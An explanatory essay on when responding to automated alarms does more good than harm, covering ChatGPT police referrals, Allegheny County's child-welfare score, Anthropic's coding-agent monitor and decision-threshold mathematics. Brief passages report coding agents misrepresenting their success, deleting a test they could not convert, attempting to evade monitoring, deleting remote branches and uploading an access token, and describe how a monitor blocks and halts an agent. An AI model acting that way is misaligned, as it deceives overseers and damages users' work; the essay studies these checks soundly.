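# When acting on an AI system's alarm is itself a source of harm

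## What can an AI system's alarm set in motion, and whom can the response hurt?

An alarm, or flag, is a signal from an automated system that a person, an account or an AI agent may be dangerous or in danger. Companies and public agencies use such systems to screen chat conversations, reports of child abuse and the work of other AI programs. The response is whatever happens because of the alarm, from a second look at a file to a police visit to someone's home. A response can save a life, but it can also injure people, including some who did nothing wrong, so deciding how to respond is a separate problem from building a better detector.

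OpenAI scans ChatGPT users' conversations for signs of planned violence. When the software flags one, a trained employee judges whether the user is writing fiction, venting or preparing to hurt someone, and decides whether to tell the police. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, when someone calls a hotline about a neglected child, a statistical model turns county records about the family into a score that helps staff decide whether to investigate. The county has used the model since August 2016, according to its Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

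An AI system can also raise an alarm about another AI system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, an AI program that runs commands on a computer to finish a task. In one example, a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a piece of software. The agent finds the branches on a remote server and issues a command to delete them. The monitor, a second AI model that checks the agent's commands, blocks this one because the programmer may have meant only the local copies.

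### From detector to response

In all three cases, a detector raises an alarm, a person or a program reviews it, and a response may follow. The cases differ in the step at which a person decides.

At OpenAI, automated systems flag content before a person reviews it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (models trained to sort content into kinds), reasoning models and blocklists among them. The company also acts on reports from users and outsiders, as OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains. A reviewer then reads the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the account or send the case up for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. If they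 find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company reports the user to the police on its own initiative, which is called a referral. Users can appeal a ban, but a referral is harder to take back because the police already have the information.

People also make decisions after an AI system raises an alarm. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the Palm Beach Post, describes a referral that ended in an arrest. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida typed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend into ChatGPT. The software flagged the chats, OpenAI's reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest, and detectives compared the chat logs with text messages the man had sent the woman. OpenAI's reviewers would not ordinarily have access to those messages.

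In Allegheny County, child welfare screeners check the caller's information against official data and add missing household members before they generate a risk score, according to the county human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). A high score can come with a default recommendation to investigate, but a supervisor makes the final decision. The county withholds the score from investigators who might visit the home so that it cannot bias them, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

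Other responses need no human decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems to fixate on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Anthropic's monitor also blocks a command on its own and sends the refusal back to the agent, which then looks for a safer way to do the job. The system halts the agent only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. It then asks the user what to do, or ends the run if no user is present.

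Having a person review an AI system's alarm doesn't guarantee much judgment. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests, and warns that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. Volume is also a problem for professional reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search.

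The number of cases reported outside the company depends heavily on the kind of danger. OpenAI made over 200 police referrals about possible violence in the third quarter of 2026. In the first half of the same year, it sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Neither figure includes government requests for data, such as the 28 emergency requests OpenAI counted in those six months.

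### How often is an alarm true?

A detector can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm when the feared thing is absent, or it can miss a dangerous case. A dangerous case also counts as a miss if it raises an alarm but nobody acts on it. How many alarms are false depends partly on the base rate, the share of all monitored cases in which the feared thing is present. The person who has to respond mostly wants to know the predictive value, the share of alarms that are true.

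A detector with a low error rate can still have a low predictive value, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10 of whom are dangerous. The detector flags 9 of the 10, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. Reviewers then read all of these cases and pass on 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
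|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | about 1,000 | about 0.9% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 8.1 | about 20 | about 29% |

This detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless users, but more than 99% of its alarms are false. There are about 100,000 harmless users for every dangerous one, so it flags about 100 harmless users for each dangerous user it could catch.

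The same calculation can be done in odds, which makes it easier to change one number at a time. Before any alarm, the odds that a given user is dangerous are about 1 to 100,000. The detector flags 90% of dangerous users and 0.1% of harmless ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.001, or 900. That gives 0.009 to 1, a probability of about 0.9%. A reviewer's decision to pass the case on multiplies the odds again by 0.9/0.02, or 45, giving about 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29%. The factor of 45 must reflect reviewers' accuracy on flagged conversations, because the detector has already removed easy cases such as recipes, and most of what remains looks like a threat.

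The share of a detector's alarms that are true depends on how common the behaviour is. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. In around 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by announcing that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it could not convert. Severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. If a detector with the invented error rates above checked a million sessions for one of these behaviours, it would raise 18,000 true alarms and 980 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be true even before anyone reviewed them. Zhang's sessions came from one public dataset and Transluce's own use, and other agents may behave better or worse. Still, a rule for responding to alarms about coding agents could be far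 too aggressive for alarms about people, even if the two detectors were equally accurate.

Review also discards some true alarms. In the invented example, it removes 98% of the false alarms but also drops 0.9 of the 9 true ones, so on average 1.9 of the 10 dangerous users get through the whole chain. Anthropic found the same tradeoff when it tested checks on its coding agent's commands. A quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless commands. A slower second check cut that to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous commands that slipped through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 6.6% and 17% figures are based on only 52 real cases.

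Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for police referrals with real numbers. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many users or conversations were behind its figure, or how many referrals led to an arrest or a charge. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not listed the metrics it will contain.

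Even with complete figures, we would still have to define a true alarm, because an alarm is true or false only relative to a particular feared outcome. A user could count as dangerous if he has formed a plan, or only if he would have carried it out. Police can sometimes establish that he had a plan, but once they have stopped him, it is much harder to know whether he would have gone through with it. The Allegheny score has a related problem. It estimates a family's likely future involvement with the child welfare system, which the county can count in its records, but people fear harm to the child.

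### Who can be hurt

A bad response most obviously hurts people who were wrongly flagged. In the invented example, reviewers pass on about 20 harmless users along with 8 dangerous ones, so if the company refers every such case to the police, most of the people it reports are innocent. Another 980 harmless users are not reported, but a stranger has read their private conversations, which is a much smaller injury that affects many more people.

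It is often unclear for months whether someone belongs in this group, and detention and prosecution do harm before a court has settled whether the alarm was true. Rijo recounts the case of a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation with ChatGPT. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, reports that a woman in Florida faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas.

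A response can also hurt people who were rightly flagged. The Florida analyst pleaded guilty to three charges. According to Huxiu, he avoided prison but received eight years of probation, with an ankle monitor for the first two. Many people will think the woman's safety justifies this harm to him, and they are probably right. The harm is much harder to defend in other cases, such as when software correctly detects that someone is suicidal and the officers who arrive injure that person.

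The response to an alarm can hurt bystanders who did nothing to cause it. A police visit frightens everyone in the house, and an investigation of one parent affects the other parent and all the children. The order protects the Brazilian boy if his father meant to kill him, but that is disputed, and otherwise the boy has lost his father's company for nothing. With an AI agent, the bystanders are usually colleagues and customers who depend on the work. If the agent is halted midway through a change to a shared database, they can be worse off than if the change had been finished or never started.

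The hardest harm to see falls on people who hear about the response and change their behaviour. Someone with violent thoughts may stop talking about them, to a chatbot or to anyone, for fear of being reported. Huxiu raises this worry and compares it to the conflict between a therapist's duty of confidentiality and the duty to warn a potential victim. The article also notes that OpenAI treats threats against others differently from self-harm, which it does not report to the police, but a frightened user may not know that. This effect is plausible but has not been measured. If it is real, it also weakens the detector. If 3 of the 10 dangerous users in the invented example moved to an unmonitored service, the detector would catch about 6 instead of 9, the roughly 1,000 false alarms would remain, and the predictive value would fall from 0.9% to 0.6%.

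Failing to respond also does harm, and this harm deserves the same weight. A company that ignored every alarm in the example would spare 20 innocent people a referral but leave all 10 dangerous users free to act. OpenAI's reviewers banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, months before the attack in Canada. They did not refer the case to the police because, as OpenAI wrote to a Canadian minister, they had not identified "credible and imminent planning". A screener who wrongly sets aside a hotline call may leave a child with an abuser. Coding agents have also done damage when nothing stopped them in time. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

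Inaction can even hurt the person the alarm is about. The Florida analyst told ChatGPT that he would wait for his ex-girlfriend with flowers in the car park of her gym and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself. He also said that she did not know about the threats. If OpenAI had kept the conversation private, she would have had no warning from it.

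## How likely must an alarm be true before acting on it does more good than harm?

In the invented chatbot example, reviewers pass on about 28 users, 8 of them dangerous and 20 harmless, which gives a predictive value of 29%. Whether the company should report all 28 to the police also depends on what police visits do. A predictive value of 29% is high enough if a visit merely annoys an innocent person and usually stops an attack by a dangerous one. If visits often injure people and rarely prevent anything, 29% is too low, and reporting might do more harm than good even if all 28 users were dangerous.

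Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely the disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. Medical researchers call their answer the threshold model, and the same algebra applies to alarms.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

Someone who receives an alarm either responds or doesn't, and the danger is either present or absent. That makes four outcomes. Each gets a number for how good or bad it is overall, which decision theorists call its utility:

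| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | U1 | U2 |
| Don't respond | U3 | U4 |

Let p be the probability that the alarm is true. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set it out, the expected value of responding is pU1 + (1 − p)U2, the average of the two possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The expected value of not responding is pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Subtracting one from the other shows that responding is better when

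p(U1 − U3) > (1 − p)(U4 − U2)

The difference U1 − U3 is the benefit of the response, B: how much better a dangerous case turns out if somebody responds. The difference U4 − U2 is the harm of the response, H: how much worse off a harmless person is because somebody responded. So responding is better when pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

p > H/(H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so any shared unit works. If B is nine times H, the threshold is 10%.

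*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) assigns a loss to each of the four outcomes: 95 units for an undetected disease, 15 for a disease that is detected and treated, 5 for an unneeded intervention, and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, so a doctor should intervene when the probability of disease is above 5/85, or about 6%.

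The 1975 model assumes that nobody can learn anything more before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added separate thresholds for ordering a test.

Doctors do seem to reason roughly this way. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of patients with a possible lung clot or a possible relapse of leukaemia. Fewer participants chose to treat when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm. A version of the model that also included intuition and regret fitted their choices better than the plain formula did.

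### When the response also hurts the rightly flagged

B is the benefit left after subtracting the harm that the response does to a person who really is dangerous or in danger. This subtraction is easy to forget, but it can completely change the answer.

Suppose a successful response averts 50 units of harm, and every response does 1 unit of harm to the flagged person, whether the alarm is true or false. If the response always works, B is 50 − 1 = 49, H is 1, and the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. If it works one time in ten, it averts 5 units on average, so B falls to 4 and the threshold rises to 1/5, or 20%. If it works one time in fifty, it averts 1 unit on average and causes 1, so B is zero. Responding then does no net good even if the alarm is certainly true, and does net harm if the alarm is any less certain.

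With these figures, the company in the chatbot example can check whether to act on every flag or only on the cases its reviewers pass on:

| How often the response works | B | Threshold | Act on every flag (0.9% true)? | Act on reviewed cases (29% true)? | Net harm averted by acting on the 28 reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 49 | 2% | No | Yes | 377 units |
| 1 time in 10 | 4 | 20% | No | Yes | 12 units |
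| 1 time in 50 | 0 | None | No | No | −20 units |

The reviewers did equally good work in all three rows. Even if they raised the predictive value in the last row from 29% to 99%, the company still shouldn't act on their findings. When the success rate is below one in fifty, B is negative and the formula gives meaningless thresholds such as 200%. A company in that position needs a different response, and money it spends on a better detector is wasted until it has one.

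When a response does the same harm to everyone who receives it, the alarm's probability of being true must exceed that harm divided by the average harm averted in a true case. If 29% of alarms are true, a response that causes 1 unit of harm and averts 50 when it works has to work in about 7% of true cases to break even. If only 0.9% are true, the same response would do more harm than good even if it always worked, because it would have to avert about 112 times as much harm as it causes.

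*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical example with the same structure. A drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, but 1% of the people who take it suffer a side effect that is just as bad. For someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect. The threshold for taking the drug is therefore a 10% risk. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

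An officer's visit may not harm everyone equally. It may be a nuisance to somebody who was never suicidal and a serious danger to somebody who is. Say it does 1 unit of harm to the first person and 10 to the second. If the visit averts 50 units of harm one time in ten, B is 5 − 10 = −5, so on average it hurts the people it's supposed to save. When the visit did 1 unit of harm to everybody, it passed with an alarm that was 29% likely to be true.

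### Net benefit

The threshold applies to one case at a time. To choose between two detectors, or between a detector and no detector, someone has to add up the results over everybody the detector monitors. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way of doing this that needs only the data from a test of the detector and a threshold. The quantity they calculate is called the net benefit:

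Net benefit = true alarms/N − (false alarms/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here N is the number of monitored cases and t is the action threshold. Since t = H/(H + B), the factor t/(1 − t) equals H/B. Multiplying the number of false alarms by this factor gives the number of true alarms needed to offset their harm.

The probability threshold for acting on an alarm implies how many false alarms are acceptable for each true one. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* gives the example of a panel that is exactly undecided about aggressive treatment for heart attack patients with a 2% risk of dying within 30 days. The panel must think that a 2% chance of helping balances a 98% chance of treating someone needlessly, so it would accept 49 false positives for each true one. At a threshold of 20%, only four false alarms would be acceptable for each true one.

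*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a case where a test that seems useful does harm. Of 100 men with a suspicious blood result, 25 have an aggressive prostate cancer. Doctors could take a tissue sample from all 100, or only from the 72 who test positive for a new marker. The marker finds 22 of the 25 cancers and spares 25 healthy men the procedure.

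A urologist who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10% and an exchange rate of 1/9. For every 100 men, biopsying everyone then has a net benefit of 25 − 75/9, or 16.7 true positives. Using the marker gives 22 − 50/9, or 16.4, so this urologist should ignore the marker. At a threshold of 20%, the exchange rate is 1/4 and using the marker has the higher net benefit, 9.5 compared with 6.25 for biopsying everyone. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, and here the lines for the two strategies cross at about 11%.

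For the million chatbot users, with a threshold of 2%, the same sum gives 9 − 1,000/49, or about −11, if the company acts on every flag. If it acts only on the reviewed cases, the sum is 8.1 − 20/49, or about 7.7, so the review does much more good than harm even though it loses some true alarms.

Two policies need no detector: never responding and always responding. Never responding has a net benefit of zero by definition. Responding to every monitored case has a net benefit equal to the base rate minus the product of the exchange rate and the share of harmless cases. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that this net benefit falls to zero exactly where the threshold equals the base rate. He also shows that a detector beats never responding if the share of true cases among those it flags is above the threshold, and beats always responding if the share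 of true cases among those it doesn't flag is below the threshold.

Always responding is sometimes right, though sending the police to everyone would be absurd at any plausible threshold when only 10 people in a million are dangerous. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) considers a condition that affects 20% of patients and is fatal if missed, but can be cured by a fairly harmless treatment. At a threshold of 5%, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.158. A test that catches half the cases and wrongly flags only 5% of healthy patients has a net benefit of 0.098, which is worse than treating everyone. A test that catches 95% of cases and wrongly flags half of healthy patients has a net benefit of 0.169, the highest of the three.

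The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, ranks these options in nearly the opposite order. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, and it favours the test that misses half the cases because most patients are healthy and that test is right about them. A company that buys whichever detector has the best accuracy score may choose the wrong one for the same reason.

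Net benefit can also mislead when the response to an alarm isn't specified. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes software that predicts which neurological intensive care patients will die in hospital. Its net benefit was higher than that of treating all patients or none as high-risk. But nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high-risk survived, and the researchers warn against using its threshold to decide whose treatment to limit. Closer monitoring might be a sensible response to a prediction that is right about 30% of the time, but turning off a ventilator is not. As Hoessly argues, net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold isn't tied to the real harms and benefits of a specific action.

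### Who is dangerous and who benefits

So far, we have treated B as the same for every true alarm. In practice, a response may work on only some people, and they aren't necessarily the people at highest risk.

Suppose a company flags two groups of users. In the first, 40% are dangerous, but a visit stops only 2% of the dangerous ones. In the second, 10% are dangerous, and a visit stops half of them. If stopping a dangerous person prevents 50 units of harm and each visit causes 1 unit, then a visit to the first group causes 0.6 units more harm than it prevents on average, while a visit to the second prevents 1.5 units more than it causes. A company that visited the riskiest users first would therefore start with the group it shouldn't visit at all.

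The quantity that matters here is the average difference that intervening makes for people with characteristics x. Statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect and write it as E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], where Y(1) is what happens to a person if somebody intervenes and Y(0) is what happens if nobody does. A risk score estimates only Y(0), the outcome without intervention.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) examines how people's risk related to how much they benefited in five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller school classes. In most of them, the people at highest risk benefited more on average, but benefits also varied a great deal among people at the same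 risk.

When the researchers gave their model part of the outcome data in advance so that it could estimate effects accurately, choosing people by effect did much better than choosing them by risk. This held even when they deliberately biased the data, for instance by removing treated people for whom the treatment had gone well, and when they gave extra weight to helping the people who were worst off. But without the advance data, the information from most of the trials was too limited to show who would benefit. The study therefore strongly supports measuring effects but gives little reason to trust the estimates anyone could make today.

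The data on police visits are probably worse, since nobody can see what a person would have done without the visit. If police mostly visit the people who seem most dangerous, those people may do more harm afterwards than people who weren't visited, even if every visit helps a little. A randomised trial would fix this, but few people would agree to let chance decide whether police respond to a credible threat.

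Predictions can also fail to help in schools. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite an observational study which found that a Wisconsin system for predicting which pupils will drop out had little or no effect on their success. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues argue that an evaluation should follow the whole chain from prediction to decision to outcome, because a model can be accurate without changing outcomes.

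### Counting the same risk twice

Even with good estimates, it's easy to put the wrong probability into the formula. A "dangerous" user could mean someone who has formed a plan or someone who would carry it out. Either definition leads to the same decision, as long as p and B are both based on it.

Suppose 29% of the reviewed users have a plan to attack, one in ten of them would carry it out, and an attack does 500 units of harm. If "dangerous" means having a plan, a dangerous user does 50 units of harm on average. For a response that always works and does 1 unit of harm itself, the threshold is then 2%, and 29% is about 14 times that. If "dangerous" means that an attack will follow, the probability is only 2.9%, but the harm is 500 units, so the threshold falls to 0.2% and the probability is still about 14 times the threshold.

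Mixing the two leads to errors. Comparing the 2.9% chance of an attack with the 2% threshold discounts twice for the planners who would never act, because the 50 units already include that discount. This makes a clear case for responding look marginal. Comparing 29% with 0.2% makes the opposite mistake and exaggerates the case tenfold.

Djulbegovic and colleagues found this kind of double counting in medicine. Their example is a blood thinner for patients who have already had one clot. In the trial they use, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of about 81%. The drug also caused major bleeding in 4.8% of patients. The usual formula then gives a threshold of 0.048/(0.812 × 0.071), or 83%, but no doctor requires an 83% chance of another clot before prescribing the drug.

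They argue that the calculation fails because it defines the disease as the event the drug is supposed to prevent, so the risk of a clot enters both the probability of disease and the benefit of treatment. They propose treating the patient's tendency to clot as certain, since the first clot has already shown it, and calculating how high the risk of another clot must be for treatment to do more good than harm. The threshold is then 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%, which is below the placebo group's risk of 7.1%.

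The 83% is how certain a doctor must be, before giving the drug, that a patient has a tendency to clot which leads to a new clot 7.1% of the time. It is 100% certain that these patients have that tendency, so both calculations favour the drug. Comparing the 83% with the risk of another clot is a mistake. People using an alarm system can easily make the same mistake when its score predicts an event, such as an attack, but they describe the score as the chance that someone is "dangerous".

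### Objections to weighing harms

A patient who risks a drug's side effects may also be cured by it, but an innocent man whom the police visit because of a chatbot's alarm gets nothing in return. The benefit of acting on such alarms goes to strangers whom someone else was threatening. Many people doubt that a gain to one person can cancel a loss to another.

One reply is that anyone could be a victim or the subject of a false alarm, so a policy that does more good than harm improves everyone's prospects. That is true only if both risks are spread evenly. Novelists who write about murder will trigger more than their share of false alarms without being any safer than their neighbours.

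A better reply is to count harm to innocent people more heavily and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a unit of harm to someone wrongly flagged counts three times as much as any other unit. For the response that always works, H is now 3 and B is still 49, so the threshold rises from 2% to about 6%, and a 29% chance is still well above it. For the response that works one time in ten, the threshold rises from 20% to 43%, and 29% is no longer enough. The objection is strongest against responses that rarely work. This reply won't satisfy someone who rejects all such trade-offs, but a company makes them even if it refuses to calculate. If it reports everyone its reviewers refer, it already accepts about 2.5 false alarms for each true one.

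Rights raise a different difficulty, because some responses may be wrong even when their expected benefits outweigh their expected harms. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, accept that a rational decision must take account of duties to the individual and the patient's autonomy as well as the total good. The natural way to fit rights into the threshold model is to apply them first. If nobody may lock up a person who has done nothing, detention is ruled out, and the threshold model only helps to choose among the remaining responses. A response must then both respect rights and meet the threshold.

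But rights can't replace the threshold entirely. If innocent people had an absolute right not to be harmed by an alarm, no one could respond to an uncertain alarm at all, even by having a stranger read the flagged chat. A right usually comes with a standard of proof, such as the "imminent and credible" risk that OpenAI requires before a referral. That standard is also a threshold, though a legislature may deliberately set it higher than H/(H + B). The person under threat also has a claim to protection, so appealing to rights doesn't automatically favour doing nothing.

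The most practical objection is that nobody knows H and B. Nobody can say, for example, how many frightening visits to innocent people do as much harm as one murder. Vickers and his co-authors think this problem is easier than it sounds, because a decision-maker needs only a plausible range of thresholds. Their imagined urologist rules out thresholds below 5% because that is roughly how common aggressive cancer is among 70-year-olds, and no one wants to biopsy all of them. He rules out thresholds above 20% because he can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at that risk. The score can't be used to decide anything if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low.

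Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tried asking groups directly. Postgraduate health students, most of them doctors, listed the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act. After a discussion, each student divided 100 points among the harms. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly. For isolating someone who might have COVID-19, early in the outbreak and without reliable tests, the threshold was 43%. That decision resembles a police referral more than most medical decisions do, because isolation burdens one person mainly to protect others.

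These thresholds also vary with who is asked and how. Two groups that considered when to switch HIV patients to a second-line treatment chose 24% and 46%, and the second group chose about 42% when it repeated the exercise. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, the method gave thresholds of roughly 50%, but when students judged descriptions of individual patients, they chose the treatment at about 36%. They also needed less proof to isolate a described person than to isolate people in general. If reviewers of chat logs behave the same way, a vivid conversation may lead them to act on evidence they would consider insufficient in a policy meeting.

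A sensitivity analysis shows how much these disagreements matter. It repeats the calculation over the whole range of plausible values and checks whether the decision changes. The table gives thresholds for a response that costs everyone 1 unit:

| How often the response works | 20 units averted per success | 50 units averted | 200 units averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 time in 10 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
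| 1 time in 50 | None | None | 25% |

The unreviewed flags, at 0.9%, fall below the threshold in every cell, so even people who disagree about everything in the table can agree not to call the police on those. The reviewed cases, at 29%, meet the threshold in six cells and fall below it in three, so the decision depends on the estimates. It is usually most useful to find out how often the response works, because that is a matter of fact, while the value of an averted attack is partly a matter of judgment.

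Djulbegovic and colleagues did the same for the blood thinner. The threshold is 0.3% for patients who will accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot and 5.9% for those who consider the two equally bad. The placebo group's 7.1% risk is above this whole range, so the drug is worthwhile for patients with any of these preferences. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses a wide range from the start, comparing screening tools for opioid misuse at every threshold from 5% to 50%. A threshold should not be a round number picked because it is easy to remember. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) explains how such a cutoff puts patients at avoidable risk when the best one lies elsewhere.

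Finally, a rare catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If a successful response averts a massacre worth 1,000,000 units of harm, but responses succeed only one time in ten and each does 1 unit of harm, the threshold drops to 0.001%. That is the base rate in the chatbot example, so sending the police to all million users would break even.

Thresholds far higher than that already make doctors uneasy. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale cite an estimate that treating suspected tuberculosis does 36 times as much good in a true case as harm in a false one, which implies a threshold of about 2.7%. Most patients treated at that level wouldn't have the disease, and the three authors call this hardly rational. Including doctors' regret about needless harm raised the threshold to between 20% and 60%. But if the figure of 36 includes every harm, treatment breaks even when 36 healthy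 people are treated for each sick one, so the doctors' unease doesn't refute the lower threshold. Their regret may indicate that the figure leaves something out, such as costs or the strain on a clinic, in which case H should be corrected.

Much the same applies to the massacre, which hardly any dangerous user could or would carry out. If only one in 20,000 would, the average harm per dangerous user falls back to 50 units. The harm per response also rises above 1 unit when police make a million visits, because they can't answer other calls during those visits. After these corrections, it's worth doing the calculation with and without the massacre. If the decision changes, it depends entirely on an estimate of a very small probability, and whoever wants to act should have to defend that estimate.

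Some threats will pass this test and deserve a response even when they are very unlikely. The best candidates are enormous harms with a response that usually works and has few downsides, like antibiotics for an infection that would otherwise kill. A police raid on a user with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous also targets an enormous harm, but it doesn't usually work and its downsides are significant.

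## When is it better to check, wait or respond more mildly?

The action threshold covers only two choices, responding in full or doing nothing, but whoever receives an alarm usually has others. A company can have someone read the flagged conversation, wait to see what the user writes next, or message the user instead of sending the police. For many alarms, one of these is better than either sending the police or doing nothing.

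### Two thresholds instead of one

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* describes two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can order a test. Below the lower threshold, the disease is too unlikely to justify testing or treatment. Above the upper one, it is likely enough that the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and follow the result.

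Let s be the share of true alarms that a check confirms, f the share of false alarms that it wrongly confirms, and c the harm and expense of the check itself. Checking an alarm and acting on the result then does psB − (1 − p)fH − c units of good on average. Doing nothing does zero, and responding at once does pB − (1 − p)H. Checking is exactly as good as doing nothing at the lower threshold and exactly as good as responding at once at the upper one. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the solutions, which in this notation are:

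Lower threshold = (fH + c)/(fH + sB)

Upper threshold = ((1 − f)H − c)/((1 − f)H + (1 − s)B)

In the invented chatbot example, reviewers confirm 90% of true alarms and 2% of false ones. For a police visit that always works, B is 49 and H is 1, so one unit is the harm of a needless visit. The thresholds then depend on what a review costs:

| Cost of one review | Do nothing below | Respond at once above |
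|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 17% |
| 0.1 units | 0.3% | 15% |
| 0.5 units | 1.2% | 8% |
| 0.86 units | 2% | 2% |

If reviews are cheap, the company should review its raw flags, each of which has a 0.9% chance of being true. As reviews get more expensive, the two thresholds move closer together. They meet at the original action threshold of 2% when a review costs about 0.86 units, and a review that costs more than that is never worth doing.

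Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, describe a real brain infection with almost the same numbers. They assume that treatment is worthwhile when the chance of infection is above 2%, and that a negative test divides the odds by ten. They read the upper threshold off a chart as about 20%; the exact figure is 17%. A doctor who puts the chance above that before testing should treat even if the test is negative. The test may still be useful for other purposes, such as detecting drug resistance, but the decision to treat shouldn't depend on it.

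### What a review is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the decision-maker can see a piece of information first. Without review, the chatbot company's best option is to do nothing, because visiting every flagged user would do more harm than good. Review raises the share of flags that are true alarms from 0.9% to 29%, and acting on the reviewed cases gains 377 units. The review is therefore worth the full 377 units, or 0.37 units for each of the roughly 1,009 flags. A perfect review would be worth 9 × 49, or 441 units, so these reviewers provide about 85% of what any check could.

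The reviews are worthwhile only if the expense and harm of each one total less than 0.37 units. If a needless police visit does $1,000 worth of harm, that limit is about $370 per review, including any harm the user suffers when a stranger reads his chats.

That figure depends heavily on how often a police visit works. If a visit works one time in ten, the same reviews are worth 12 units in total. The company should then spend no more than about $12 per flag, which may not cover a trained reviewer's time on a difficult case. If a visit works one time in fifty, B is zero and the reviews are worth nothing. Allenbrand (2026) proves the general rule for medical tests in *DECIDE-Lab*: a test has value only if at least one possible result would change what the doctor does.

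The same rule shows when to ask for a second opinion. Suppose another reviewer, just as accurate, rereads the 28 cases that the first one forwarded. If visits always work, following the second reviewer does about 20 units of net harm. It spares nearly all the innocent people a visit, but it also clears 0.8 dangerous users, and that harm outweighs the benefit. If visits work one time in ten, the second review does about 16 units of good, which is more than the first review did. A company whose response rarely works should therefore check more thoroughly before using it.

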